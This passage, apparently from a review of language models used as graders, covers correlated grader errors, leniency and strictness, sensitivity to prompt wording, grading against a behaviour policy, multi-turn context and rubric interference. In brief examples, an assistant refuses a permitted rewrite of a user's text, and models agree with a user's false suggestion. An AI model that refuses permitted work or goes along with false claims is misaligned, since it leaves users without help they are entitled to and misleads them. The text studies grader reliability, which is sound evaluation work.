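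Graders' errors can be related even when overlap is low. Suppose two graders each get 8 of 100 verdicts wrong, at random. On average, they would both be wrong on fewer than one item, or about 4% of the items that at least one of them got wrong. If the researchers calculated overlap this way, 16.1% is about four times what chance would produce, and a second grader would repeat roughly 28% of the first one's errors on research reports and 34% on coding.

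Rao and Callison-Burch emphasise the opposite side, describing LLM graders in their title as "wrong in the same places". They took Jev's 84 most confident errors and checked the three language models' answers to the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been unrelated to Jev's. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models and more reasoning barely changed the result for Jev.

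These percentages come from rating scales, not pass-fail criteria, and from the errors most likely to be shared. Many of those errors may also be on items with doubtful labels. Jev made 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, and 62 of them were on items where those people disagreed. On HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%.

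The two studies' results are therefore more similar than they look. On pass-fail criteria, a second grader repeats fewer than half of the first one's mistakes, but clearly more than chance would explain. The overlap is probably smaller on RuVerBench because its criteria are clearer and its labels better checked. When a label is wrong, every grader that gives the right verdict appears to make the same mistake.

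Disagreement between models is also a useful sign that an item is difficult. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) judged 4,052 items from financial reports. The models were divided on 616 items, and the analysts were also divided on 60.2% of those. Pairs of analysts agreed 81.1% of the time on average. If the labels were yes or no, that means the analysts were divided on about 28% of all items, and at roughly twice that rate when the models were divided. They would also have been divided on more than a fifth of the items where the models all agreed.

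Running the same grader again is a poor way to find its mistakes, because a grader with stable verdicts will usually repeat them. Tkachenko and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini eight times on the same answers and criteria, and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of the criteria. On coding items from RuVerBench, gpt-oss-120b gave the wrong verdict in most of nine runs on about a fifth of the criteria.

### Too lenient or too strict

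People often describe model graders as lenient, and several studies support this, though some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used a Brazilian model, Sabiá-4, to grade written answers to university entrance exams. Two people and the model judged the same 200 criteria. The people agreed with each other 94.5% of the time, while the model agreed with one of them 89.5% of the time and with the other 87.0%. The researchers report that most of the model's errors were false passes, and they consider slight leniency preferable to strictness in a benchmark that ranks models.

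The published kappas give reason to doubt this. Kappa depends on how often each grader gives a pass, so the three values limit what the pass rates could have been. They are consistent with Sabiá-4 being too lenient only if the two human graders failed about four criteria in five. That would make the sample far harder than the benchmark, where the weakest of 21 models scored 4.18 out of 10. If the human graders passed about four in five, which is closer to what most of the models scored, the same kappas would mean that Sabiá-4 was too strict. The counts of false passes and false fails would show which is true.

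The evidence of leniency is clearer for brevity. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026), 12 people with software training judged 24 explanations of program failures. They passed the explanations on brevity 58% of the time. GPT-5 mini passed them 84% of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 88% and Grok 4.1 Fast 99%.

However, the 12 people had no shared standard of brevity for the models to match. They didn't reach a unanimous verdict on the brevity of any of the 24 explanations, and on average only two-thirds of the people sided with the majority. A limit such as "no more than 100 words" would have removed most of the disagreement, and software could have checked it.

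Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the models are reliable on the other three criteria, which ask whether the explanation identifies the problem, gives a clear causal chain and suggests useful next steps. The models agreed with individual people 74% to 88% of the time on these. But people passed most of the explanations, so a grader that passed every one would have agreed with them 78% to 91% of the time. None of the three models beat that grader on any of these criteria, and Grok 4.1 Fast passed every explanation on next steps. The models may well understand causal explanations, but this sample contains too few failures to show it.

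*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the rule for passing matters. Models graded each research plan against about ten criteria. For every criterion, the grader also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws, and a single violation meant a fail. Human experts judged plans for 100 research goals and were more generous, passing a criterion if the plan addressed it "even if imperfectly". They passed 74% of the criteria for one model's plans and 80% for another's.

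Under the strict rule, Claude Sonnet 4 passed reference plans that a model had summarised from published papers on only 24% of their criteria. These were different plans, so the gap is only a rough measure of strictness, but it is large. It doesn't show that the model was too strict, because its rule required a fail for a single flaw, while the experts tolerated such flaws. The rule wasn't the only source of disagreement. When three leading models graded under the same guidelines as the experts, their majority verdict still had a kappa of only 0.30 with the experts' consensus.

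The same study also found that smaller models were too lenient when they graded directly. Goel and colleagues told them to list a plan's weaknesses first, which made them stricter and brought their grades closer to those of larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4, though not necessarily closer to those of the experts, who were more generous.

#### Partial fulfilment and added requirements

One explanation for these differences is that graders interpret partly met criteria differently. Peng and colleagues read through the leading models' errors and found two main kinds. In *partial satisfaction*, the grader passes an answer that meets only part of the criterion. In *requirement expansion*, the grader fails an answer for missing something the criterion doesn't ask for.

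Model graders can be too lenient or too strict. One criterion required a table row to give a study's title, a statistical result and a finding about industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave none of these, only the market, the period and the main conclusion. GPT-5.4 passed a coding agent that was required to combine repetitive tests but combined only some of them. Claude Opus 4.7 was too strict when it failed an answer that described GitHub's filters for code copied from public sources because the answer didn't explicitly call them a necessary safeguard.

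Some errors fit neither kind. One criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that wrote in English, on the grounds that the user had written in English. Matching the user's language is generally sensible, but it did not meet this criterion.

The grading prompt for the research reports already includes instructions to answer "no" if the answer only partly addresses the criterion, and to accept different wording with the same meaning. Graders still passed partial answers and rejected equivalent wording, so a missing rule can't fully explain their mistakes in judging partial satisfaction.

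Model graders can be too lenient even when they can't give partial credit. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared model graders with experts on university-level mathematical proofs. The main test used six scores from 0 to 1, and the researchers then tried a strict pass-or-fail prompt in case the scale had confused the models. Lenient graders such as Llama 4 Maverick still accepted many proofs that the experts had rejected. They often identified serious flaws in their written critiques but gave those flaws too little weight and passed the proofs anyway.

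Something similar happened with the Thai law essays that divided examiners because they left out the decisive section of the law. On the essay that Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined most closely, all three main model graders identified the missing section in their rationales. Each then gave the essay a middling score, below those of the two generous examiners and well above that of the strict one. A pass-fail criterion would have allowed no middle score, so the verdict would have depended on where each grader set the threshold for passing.

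#### Asking for strictness

A single word in the prompt can make a model grade much more harshly or leniently. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), models gave numerical marks to computer science exams. With a neutral prompt, one open model, GLM-4-32B, marked half a point too high on average. When the prompt called for "strict" grading, it marked 9.4 points too low, and with "lenient" it marked 5 points too high. "Rigorous", which people might treat as a near-synonym of "strict", left almost no average error.

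Peng and colleagues tried something similar with pass-fail verdicts. Their strict prompt told graders to pass an answer only if it met the criterion explicitly and completely. On the coding items, the prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and gpt-oss-120b's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. They conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt.

That may be true, but the test used about 170 coding items, of which only about 30 would have been labelled fail. Balanced accuracy gives those 30 half the weight, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the score by nearly two points, and changing seven could account for the largest gain. The drop for Kimi K2.6, one of the stronger graders, also doesn't fit the pattern well. A safer conclusion is that a strict prompt helps a grader that passes too many answers and harms one that already fails too many,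 so a developer needs to know which error a grader tends to make before choosing the wording.

A model chosen as a grader for its strictness on one task may be permissive on another. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding items, where it often treated optional steps as required, but permissive on research reports, where it accepted near-matches. Claude Opus 4.7 was permissive on coding and strict about facts and formatting in reports.

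Model graders can differ widely in strictness even when they judge identical answers. Pan and colleagues had three models grade one small model's answers, checking all of an answer's criteria in one call and giving no rationale. GPT-5.1 scored the small model at 55%, while GPT-4o scored it at 80%. When the graders judged each criterion separately and wrote rationales, the gap between the highest and lowest scores narrowed from 25 points to 12.

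### Grading against a behaviour policy

Some evaluations replace the list of criteria with a long document about how a model should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested this with OpenAI's Model Spec, its published policy for its models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full document, a user's request and an answer from one of five OpenAI models. Each grader labelled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the researchers counted the last two labels as problems.

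Of 5,000 answers, Claude Sonnet 4 found a problem in 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Each pair of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, which implies that the three were split on about 42%. Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42.

The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every request to bring two values into conflict. In one, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The answer outlined a curriculum without either topic. o3 graded it as compliant on the grounds that nothing in it was false. Claude Sonnet 4 graded it as a violation of the policy's factual accuracy requirement because it deliberately left out two well-established theories.

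In another case, a user asked for a bank's method of assessing loans. The answer explained that the chatbot had no access to any bank's private method and gave a simplified teaching example. This time Claude Sonnet 4 passed the answer, but o3 failed it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer.

A third user asked the assistant to rewrite their great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the assistant declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the refusal as polite pushback in the user's interest. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the refusal because the policy lets the assistant transform text the user provides.

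Zhang and colleagues say that most of the disagreements they checked came from different readings of the policy, not from carelessness, and that no grader was consistently strict. The examples support the second point, since Claude Sonnet 4 was the stricter grader in the first case and the more lenient one in the second. But it flagged about 12 percentage points more answers than either other grader, so it was stricter on average.

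The graders also applied different parts of the policy. In the loan case, o3 relied on the section about regulated advice, while Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether the answer revealed private information. If both had been given the criterion "tells the user that the assistant is not a licensed financial adviser", they would probably both have failed the answer. OpenAI is better placed than a grader to say whether the policy requires that disclaimer for a teaching example.

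When graders disagree, the reported rate of violations depends heavily on how researchers combine their verdicts. On the requests that divided OpenAI's five models most, a majority of graders found a problem with all five answers 9.7% of the time. When one grader's objection was enough, the figure was 49.4%.

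## Judging an answer against the conversation before it

An answer can look fine on its own and still be wrong because of something the user said earlier. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case. A user wants to take their girlfriend out for Italian food and mentions in passing that she has nut allergies. Later the user asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home. That last message doesn't mention nuts, so a grader who reads only that message and the answer could pass a recipe for almond cake.

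### Five steps that can go wrong

A grader judging an answer against the whole conversation goes through roughly five steps. The table shows how each step can fail, using invented variations on the dessert conversation.

| Step | Variation | Grader's mistake | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the earlier turn that matters | None | Checks only that the recipes list their ingredients | Passes an almond cake |
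| Decide whether it still applies | The user says the desserts are now for a colleague who eats everything | Applies the girlfriend's allergy anyway | Fails an almond cake |
| Work out what the user is referring to | The user asks for "the first cake again, but smaller" | Compares the answer with the second cake | Fails the right cake |
| Compare the answer with the earlier turn | The recipe uses marzipan | Forgets that marzipan contains almonds | Passes the recipe |
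| Decide whether an earlier mistake excuses the answer | The assistant said earlier that marzipan is free of nuts | Accepts the marzipan because it fits the earlier turn | Passes the recipe |

The earlier turn that mentions the allergy is hard to find because the request for desserts doesn't refer to it, so the grader has to think of the risk unprompted. A model that suggested an almond cake failed to do this, and a similar model may also fail when it grades that answer.

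Users also change their minds, so an earlier instruction may no longer apply. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) describes a user who replaces a coffee brand's energetic slogan with a relaxing one and asks who the audience is now. The assistant's new answer conflicts with its old one, as it should after the user's "please change," but other cases have no such signal. In an example from *MultiChallenge*, a user bans all opinions for the entire conversation, then asks the assistant for a rating at the end. The assistant replies that the conversation was thought-provoking and interesting. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues count this as a failure, but another grader could reasonably think the user lifted the ban by asking for a rating.

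Graders can also misjudge an answer when the user refers to an earlier version of a plan. Another *MultiChallenge* user adjusts a schedule several times, then refers to the schedule as it stood before a workshop's ending time changed. The grader has to reconstruct that version before it can check the new edit. If it reconstructs the wrong one, it can pass a bad answer or fail a good one, and its rationale may still look precise.

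A grader can look at the right earlier turn and still misjudge whether two statements conflict. In another example, an assistant says that the Moon is about 384,400 kilometres away. The user later asks how far light travels from the Earth towards the Moon in one second, and the assistant says 300,000 kilometres. Both figures can be right, since light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, but Sirdeshmukh and colleagues present them as a contradiction.

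### *MultiChallenge*

*MultiChallenge*, from Scale AI, contains 273 conversations of up to ten turns, averaging five turns and about 1,230 words. Each ends with a message from the user, and the tested model writes the reply. Language models drafted most of the conversations, and people then edited those drafts. The team kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed it.

The conversations cover four kinds of challenge. In *instruction retention*, the user's first message sets a rule for the whole conversation, such as never recommending films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18 for a children's festival. *Inference memory* covers cases like the nut allergy, where the last request depends on a detail mentioned only earlier. *Reliable versioned editing* involves revising a document or plan over several turns. *Self-coherence* tests whether a model stays consistent with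 what the assistant said earlier. For example, the assistant tells a user to connect a new e-reader to Wi-Fi and then register it. The user later suggests that the only thing left to do, now that the Wi-Fi works, is choose a book, and most models agree.

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues compared two ways of using a model as the grader. In the first, the grader read the whole conversation and a general description of what counts as passing that kind of challenge. To pass an inference memory challenge, for example, the answer had to recall and use the necessary context. In the second, the grader saw only the final answer and a yes-or-no question that a person had written for that conversation, such as whether any of the dessert recipes contained nuts.

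| Kind of challenge | Conversations | Matched human verdict: whole history | Matched human verdict: specific question | Match from failing every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | 44.4% | 92.3% | 71% |
| Inference memory | 113 | 37.5% | 94.6% | 79% |
| Reliable versioned editing | 41 | 31.8% | 94.9% | 81% |
| Self-coherence | 50 | 31.1% | 94.1% | 75% |
| Overall | 273 | 37.3% | 94.0% | 77% |

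(The first two percentage columns are from the paper's table, which gives 37.33% and 93.95% overall. Its text gives slightly different figures, 36.01% and 93.91%. The last column follows from the human raters' pass rates.)

Human raters passed only about 23% of the answers, so a grader that failed everything would have matched them about 77% of the time. The graders that read the whole history matched them far less often than that, and less often than a coin toss would, which is possible only if they passed many bad answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 234 would be good and 766 bad, and a grader that matched the human verdict on 373 of them must have passed between 51% and 82% of the bad ones. The share is 51% if it failed every good answer, because then all 373 matches were bad answers it caught, and it passed the other 393. The share is 82% if it passed every good answer, because then only 139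 of the matches were bad answers it caught, and it passed the other 627.

This fits the researchers' explanation. All six models failed most of the test, so there was little reason to expect them to notice, when grading, the things they had missed when writing answers.

The specific questions worked well even when compared with a grader that fails every answer. Human raters and the model grader passed almost the same share of answers, which implies a kappa of about 0.83. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, scored 42.8% with the model grader and 41.4% with human raters.

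However, one grader had the history and a general standard, while the other had a specific question and no history, so the comparison can't show whether the history itself confuses graders. A fairer test would include a third grader with both the history and the specific question. The 94% is also higher because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues left out conversations whose question was too hard for current models to answer.

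The published example doesn't fit the paper's rule that "yes" means a pass. It asks whether the desserts contain nuts, so a "yes" should mean a fail. Software that applied the rule literally would pass an answer that suggested almond cake.

For a March 2026 revision of MultiChallenge, Scale AI reviewed every task and changed about 54 of them, a fifth of the total (Gupta and Siegel, 2026, *MultiChallenge Update*). It tightened the yes-or-no questions and removed cases in which several different answers could plausibly count as correct. The earlier agreement figure had given little sign of a problem this large. A person and a model can easily give the same verdict on an ambiguous task, especially when most answers are clearly bad.

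The company also switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, which raised agreement with people by more than 5 percentage points. Gupta and Siegel don't give the starting figure. A rise of that size from 94% would mean agreement of about 99% or more, so the previous grader may have agreed with people less often on newer models' answers. The best model in the revised ranking scored 65.7%, so a grader that failed all of that model's answers would be right about only a third of them.

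### What the specific question leaves out

If the question is whether the recipes contain nuts, the grader only has to check the ingredients. The person who wrote the question has already found the allergy, decided that it still applies and worked out whom the desserts are for.

But the question catches only the failure its author foresaw. If the user had also said that their girlfriend hates coffee, a tiramisu would still pass. So would a fruit salad without the list of ingredients the user asked for.

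A pass also doesn't prove that the model remembered the allergy, because many desserts contain no nuts. A model that suggests panna cotta may have avoided them by chance. Another model might offer walnut brownies and add, "Leave out the walnuts because of your girlfriend's allergy." A strict grader could fail that answer because the recipe lists walnuts, even though the model clearly remembered the allergy.

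More questions per conversation would cover more of these cases, but writing them takes time. Trained people already needed an average of 74 minutes to finish one *MultiChallenge* conversation from a model's draft, and 154 minutes from scratch. A question's author may also misread the history, and every grader who uses the question will then repeat the mistake.

This division of work probably explains an odd result in *RUBRICEVAL*, the benchmark of disputed verdicts described earlier. Pan and colleagues found that criteria from multi-turn conversations were comparatively easy to grade. In the hard half of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on these criteria and 63.1% overall. Gemini 3 Pro had 87.8% on them and 83.0% overall.

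Pan and colleagues tentatively suggest that the history gives graders extra clues. It seems at least as likely that much of the advantage came from the criteria, which named the rule to check. The advantage also disappeared when a grader judged an answer's whole list of criteria in one call. Multi-turn conversations were then the hardest of the four categories, and GPT-4.1 scored 57.9% on them compared with 70.4% overall. Graders may find the right part of a conversation more easily with a single criterion than with a long list.

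Pan and colleagues didn't test either explanation. They could, for instance, have hidden the history to see which verdicts changed. These criteria also weren't easy for every grader. On those about coherence across turns, Qwen3-235B was right 91.0% of the time, but o3-mini was right only 74.2% of the time, below its own average of 81.4%.

### Graders that read the conversation and get a narrow question

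*NC-Bench* (2026) comes closer to the test that *MultiChallenge* lacks. Its graders read the conversation and put the reply into one of a few categories suited to the situation. If the user has asked the assistant to repeat something, the choices are "repeat", "paraphrase", "answer" and "other". The category then determines whether the reply passes. On a sample of 60 replies, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B each matched a human annotator's pass-fail verdicts 95% of the time. The sample is small, and a request to repeat something probably depends on the last turn or two, not on a detail from much earlier. Still, the result suggests that seeing the history doesn't by itself make a grader unreliable.

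Newer model graders can also handle full conversations. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged spoken conversations on a scale of yes, partly and no. It matched the majority of five human experts on 89.3% of 140 judgments, while the experts agreed with one another 77% to 88% of the time. Graders still seem to do better on narrow questions. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a model grader and people agreed well on whether an AI agent had completed the user's task (kappa 0.68), but less well on five aspects of dialogue quality (0.53). Model graders did poorly in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, which covers the broader quality of long dialogues written by professional scriptwriters.

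A grader may reach the correct verdict despite misreading the conversation. To detect this, *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of conversations about the same document, one of which has a flaw planted in a single turn. In some pairs, the flaw is that the assistant contradicts itself or breaks an instruction from an early turn. A grader gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

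Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first among 21 graders. Weaker graders tended to call every flaw "evasion", and the worst used that label 42 percentage points too often. Telling a grader more about the task didn't necessarily help. None of four rewritten prompts brought Claude Opus 4.7 up to the level of its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

The graders' rankings depended on which model had written the conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the original set, and came second as a grader. When Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. A developer who uses one model both to write test conversations and to grade them may therefore overestimate how well that model takes earlier messages into account. The planted flaws also weren't always clear-cut, and when the researchers checked 120 pairs by hand, they found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label.

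### How much of the conversation graders see

People's verdicts also depend on how much of a conversation they see. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) showed crowd workers replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. Some workers saw none of the preceding conversation, some saw part and some saw all. Three workers in each group judged whether the reply was relevant, yes or no, and another three rated its usefulness on a three-level scale. Those rating usefulness also saw the user's next message.

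| What the workers saw before the reply | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| The whole conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Only the user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Workers who saw no history rated more replies as relevant and useful, apparently because they had no evidence against those replies. The almond cake reply would also get better ratings from graders who hadn't seen the history. HealthBench physicians faced a related problem when users left out relevant details, but in this study the details were in the conversation and the researchers hid them from the workers.

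Workers who saw none of the earlier conversation and workers who saw all of it gave the same usefulness rating only 14.6% of the time. If people chose evenly and at random among three levels, they would match about a third of the time. Seeing the conversation therefore seems to have moved ratings in a consistent direction instead of just adding noise.

Workers agreed more about relevance when they saw more of the history, but less about usefulness when they saw the full conversation. Siro and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to conflicting evidence. For example, a film the recommender suggests might look redundant because the user has already mentioned it, but useful because the user then says they will watch it. The instructions could have settled this by stating which evidence counts for more.

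Workers agreed most when the only context they saw was the user's first request, which is also much quicker to read than a whole conversation. This worked partly because people looking for a film rarely changed what they wanted. The first request would not be enough in the dessert conversation, where the user starts by asking for a restaurant and mentions the allergy later. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the users themselves, and they warn that workers who saw only the first request may have agreed on a less accurate label.

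Shil and Samui made a similar comparison with GPT-4o as the grader. They gave one version only the current message and reply, and gave the other the earlier conversation as well. Both rated replies from 1 to 5. On *MultiChallenge* conversations, the rank correlation with human ratings of single replies was 0.57 without the history and 0.66 with it. For whole conversations, the correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.61.

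They also planted contradictions and changes of subject in conversations of their own. Giving GPT-4o the conversation history raised its average F1 score for detecting them from 48% to 60%. Its score was lowest for changed numbers, where it rose from 34% to 47%. Including the history raised the cost from $12.40 to $27.10 per 1,000 turns.

It makes sense that the history helps a grader that has no specific question to answer, but the exact figures are less trustworthy. The planted flaws come from only six conversations, which Shil and Samui designed around the faults their own tool looks for. They also group the *MultiChallenge* conversations by length, up to 31 turns or more, although the original conversations have at most ten. In another table, they report a rank correlation of 0.73 between a model grader and people, but the correlation calculated from that table's scores is 0.33.

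### Mistakes inherited from earlier turns

Sometimes an answer is wrong because an earlier one was. Suppose the assistant misreads a recipe and says that a cake for eight people needs 400 grams of sugar instead of 200. The user then asks for enough for sixteen, and the assistant says 800 grams. It has doubled its earlier figure correctly, but the cake would have twice as much sugar as it should. A mathematics exam might give partial marks for the doubling. A pass-fail grade can't, so the criterion has to specify what counts as correct. The reply would pass if the criterion were "doubles the amount in the previous answer" and fail if it were "gives 400 grams of sugar".

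The second criterion is better for a user in the kitchen, because the assistant had a chance to notice the mistake and missed it. The first makes sense only if the test is about arithmetic. These cases are common enough to need a rule. Huang and colleagues found faults carried over from the assistant's previous turns in about one in seven of GPT-5.2's answers.

The tested model may not have made the original mistake. In *MultiChallenge*, every model continues the same fixed conversations, and the assistant's earlier turns came from whichever of six models the software picked. A model can therefore lose points for trusting a statement it would not have made. That is reasonable for a test of rescuing a conversation that has gone wrong, but less reasonable if the score is meant to describe how the model's own conversations turn out.

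Letting each model continue its own conversation avoids this but makes failures on later requests harder to explain. *ToolTurns* works this way, and every agent it tested did worse on the two follow-up requests than on the first. Follow-ups may be harder, but some agents may also have failed them because they had already failed the first request. A grader that records only the final verdict can't tell which of these caused a failure.

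The user may also introduce the mistake. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues don't count a self-contradiction as a failure if the user manipulated the model into it. But they do count the e-reader example, in which the user suggests something false and invites the assistant to agree. Most people would probably call that an honest misunderstanding, not manipulation. They don't specify in their definition how much pressure from the user counts as manipulation.

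A rule against contradictions can also lower an assistant's score for correcting itself. Shil and Samui's tool records each factual claim in a conversation and compares new claims with old ones. In their example, an assistant says that compound interest grows linearly and later says that it grows exponentially. The tool reports a contradiction and lowers the score for the later turn, even though that turn is right. It ignores changes that the user requested, but it cannot determine which of the assistant's two claims is true.

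Tang and colleagues avoid this by defining self-contradiction as a conflict with an earlier *correct* claim. They can do this because each of their conversations is based on a document that shows what is correct. Without such a document, whoever writes the criterion has to supply the fact. For the interest example, one criterion could be "states that compound interest grows exponentially" and another "tells the user that the earlier statement was wrong". An assistant that silently switches to the right answer would pass the first and fail the second. That seems fair, because the user would have two incompatible explanations and no hint about which to believe.

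### Very long histories

When a history runs to hundreds of turns, graders often don't read it. LoCoMo, a widely used test of long-term memory that Maharana and colleagues published in 2024, includes questions about very long conversations. A model grader compares each answer with a reference answer. As with the specific questions in *MultiChallenge*, the grader relies on someone else having read the history correctly.

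Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports 99 errors that would affect scores in the reference answers to 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. A system that remembered everything perfectly would therefore score about 93.6%. One reference answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. The model of the car appears only in a search term that someone had used to find the picture. Another answer gives a Sunday as the date of "last Saturday". In 24 cases, the reference answer attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

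Penfield Labs also tested the usual grader, GPT-4o mini, by giving it deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions. It accepted 62.8% of the answers that were on the right topic but left out the specific details. It caught about 89% of the answers that contained a definite error, such as a wrong name or date.

The figure of "up to 63%" therefore applies to answers written to exploit a particular weakness, not to wrong answers in general. The grader was also a small and fairly old model. Penfield Labs goes too far in claiming that score differences smaller than this error rate can't be interpreted, because how much the weakness distorts a comparison depends on how often each system gives vague answers. A system that finds the right conversation but not the right detail would gain the most, and memory systems often fail this way.

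Penfield Labs sells memory software for AI assistants and may benefit from discrediting a test that its competitors advertise, an interest it doesn't mention in its post. But it has published the full list of errors and its scripts, so others can check the work. Some of the errors are also obvious once someone points them out, such as dating "last Saturday" to a Sunday.

Independent confirmation is limited. Zep, which also sells memory software, says one category of LoCoMo questions lacked reference answers, so both Zep and its competitor Mem0 had to leave that category out. Zep also found faults in questions about images. These complaints support the view that the data are poor, but they come from another company with a financial interest and don't confirm the 99 errors or the 63%.

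The earlier conversation can also matter in ways that no reference answer captures. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is preparing for an important exam and wants to avoid distractions. Many turns later, the user asks whether to start a television series that everyone is talking about. The user isn't asking the chatbot to recall a fact, and several answers would look sensible to someone who had missed the earlier message, but a good answer takes the exam into account.

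Li and colleagues had a model write pairs of messages like these and removed pairs whose wording was too similar, so that a system couldn't find the earlier message by matching words. People then checked that a helpful answer depended on the earlier message. The researchers inserted the pairs into LoCoMo's long conversations. The grader decides whether the answer is consistent with the user's goal, values or circumstances, rather than comparing it with a reference text.

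Models did much worse on these questions than on LoCoMo's factual ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.1% on the new questions and 71.8% on the old ones, and GPT-4o scored 21.1% and 63.0%. Three specialised memory systems scored only 15% to 17% on the new questions. Penfield Labs praises the new questions and notes that people and the model grader agreed well on them. It also points out that the benchmark keeps all the original questions, along with their errors.

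Models can score low on the new questions without forgetting what the user said earlier. A model could take the exam into account and still recommend the series because one episode in the evening might do the user good. If it didn't explain this, the grader would see the same answer that a model that had forgotten the exam might give. The exam might also be over by the time the user asks. Requiring the answer to "mention the exam or ask whether it is over" would make grading easier, but it would fail an answer that only said, "Save it for next month."

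## How other criteria and earlier verdicts change a judgement

A grader needs the answer, the conversation it belongs to and the criterion, but is often given more. Developers save money by putting a whole rubric into one call, or by grading many answers in one session, where the model can still read all the earlier turns. Software that sends back a revised answer for regrading may include the old score. Any of this extra information can change the verdict, even when the answer and the criterion stay the same.

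### Other criteria in the same call

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* measures how often a verdict changes when the grader also sees other criteria. Four open models graded HealthBench answers one criterion at a time, then with other criteria in view. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed. The first two columns compare grading criteria as a group with grading each in a separate call, and the last two compare two versions of the criteria list.

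| Grader | One other criterion added | Whole list (up to ten) in one call | List reordered | Unrelated criteria added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 18.1% | 11.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 11.3% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 26.7% | 21.7% | 24.5% |

Chance explains little of this, because at least 98% of verdicts stayed the same when the researchers repeated a grading with a different random seed.

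Most of the change came with the first extra criterion, so splitting a list of ten into five pairs would do little to reduce it for Qwen3-32B. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions graded from 0 to 4, the effect grew more gradually. Qwen3-32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria in the call and 0.36 with eight.

Even Qwen3-32B kept all its verdicts on only 36% of the HealthBench answers. This low share mostly follows from the 11.3% rate at which individual verdicts changed. If ten verdicts each had that chance of changing, all ten would stay the same about 30% of the time. The 36% is also based on only about 50 test answers.

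Verdicts can shift in either direction. In one example, Qwen3-14B used a scale of 1 to 5 to grade an answer that filled in a missing term about business ethics. It gave the answer a 3 for factual support when it judged that criterion alone, because the idea was accurate but had no citation. When it judged two other criteria in the same call, it lowered that score to 2 and wrote that the answer gave no factual evidence. The score for comprehension rose from 3 to 4.

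Judging the whole list at once can change a verdict without making it worse. The two smallest graders agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they judged the whole list, and the two larger ones slightly less often. This is weak evidence either way, because GPT-4.1 is itself a model grader. Zhang and colleagues, who also checked whether critiques supported their verdicts, used the majority verdict of three stronger models as the reference. Against this reference, grading the whole list at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made a very small grader, Qwen2.5-3B, pass more criteria, especially those early or midway through the list, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

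The effect of grouping criteria also depends on the length of the material. In the human-labelled test by Peng and colleagues, grouping did far more harm on long coding records than on research reports.

People have a similar weakness, the halo effect, in which their impression of one quality affects how they rate others. Psychologists have documented it since 1920, and Rao and Callison-Burch cite it as a reason to have models judge criteria separately.

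The researchers behind the interference study also tried to train the problem away. Their method, SARA, uses a model's own one-at-a-time judgements as the target:

1. The model grades a whole list, writing a short analysis and a verdict for each criterion.
2. A slowly updated copy of the model reads each analysis with only that criterion in view.
3. Training moves the first model's word-by-word probabilities towards the copy's, while a second term in the objective preserves the format of the verdicts.

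The method needs no human labels. On HealthBench, it cut the share of changed verdicts from 26.7% to 17.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 12.6% to 9.7% for Qwen3-14B, but the share rose slightly to 11.9% for Qwen3-32B. The gains were larger on ResearchQA, where Qwen3-8B's share of changed scores fell from 22.6% to 8.6%.

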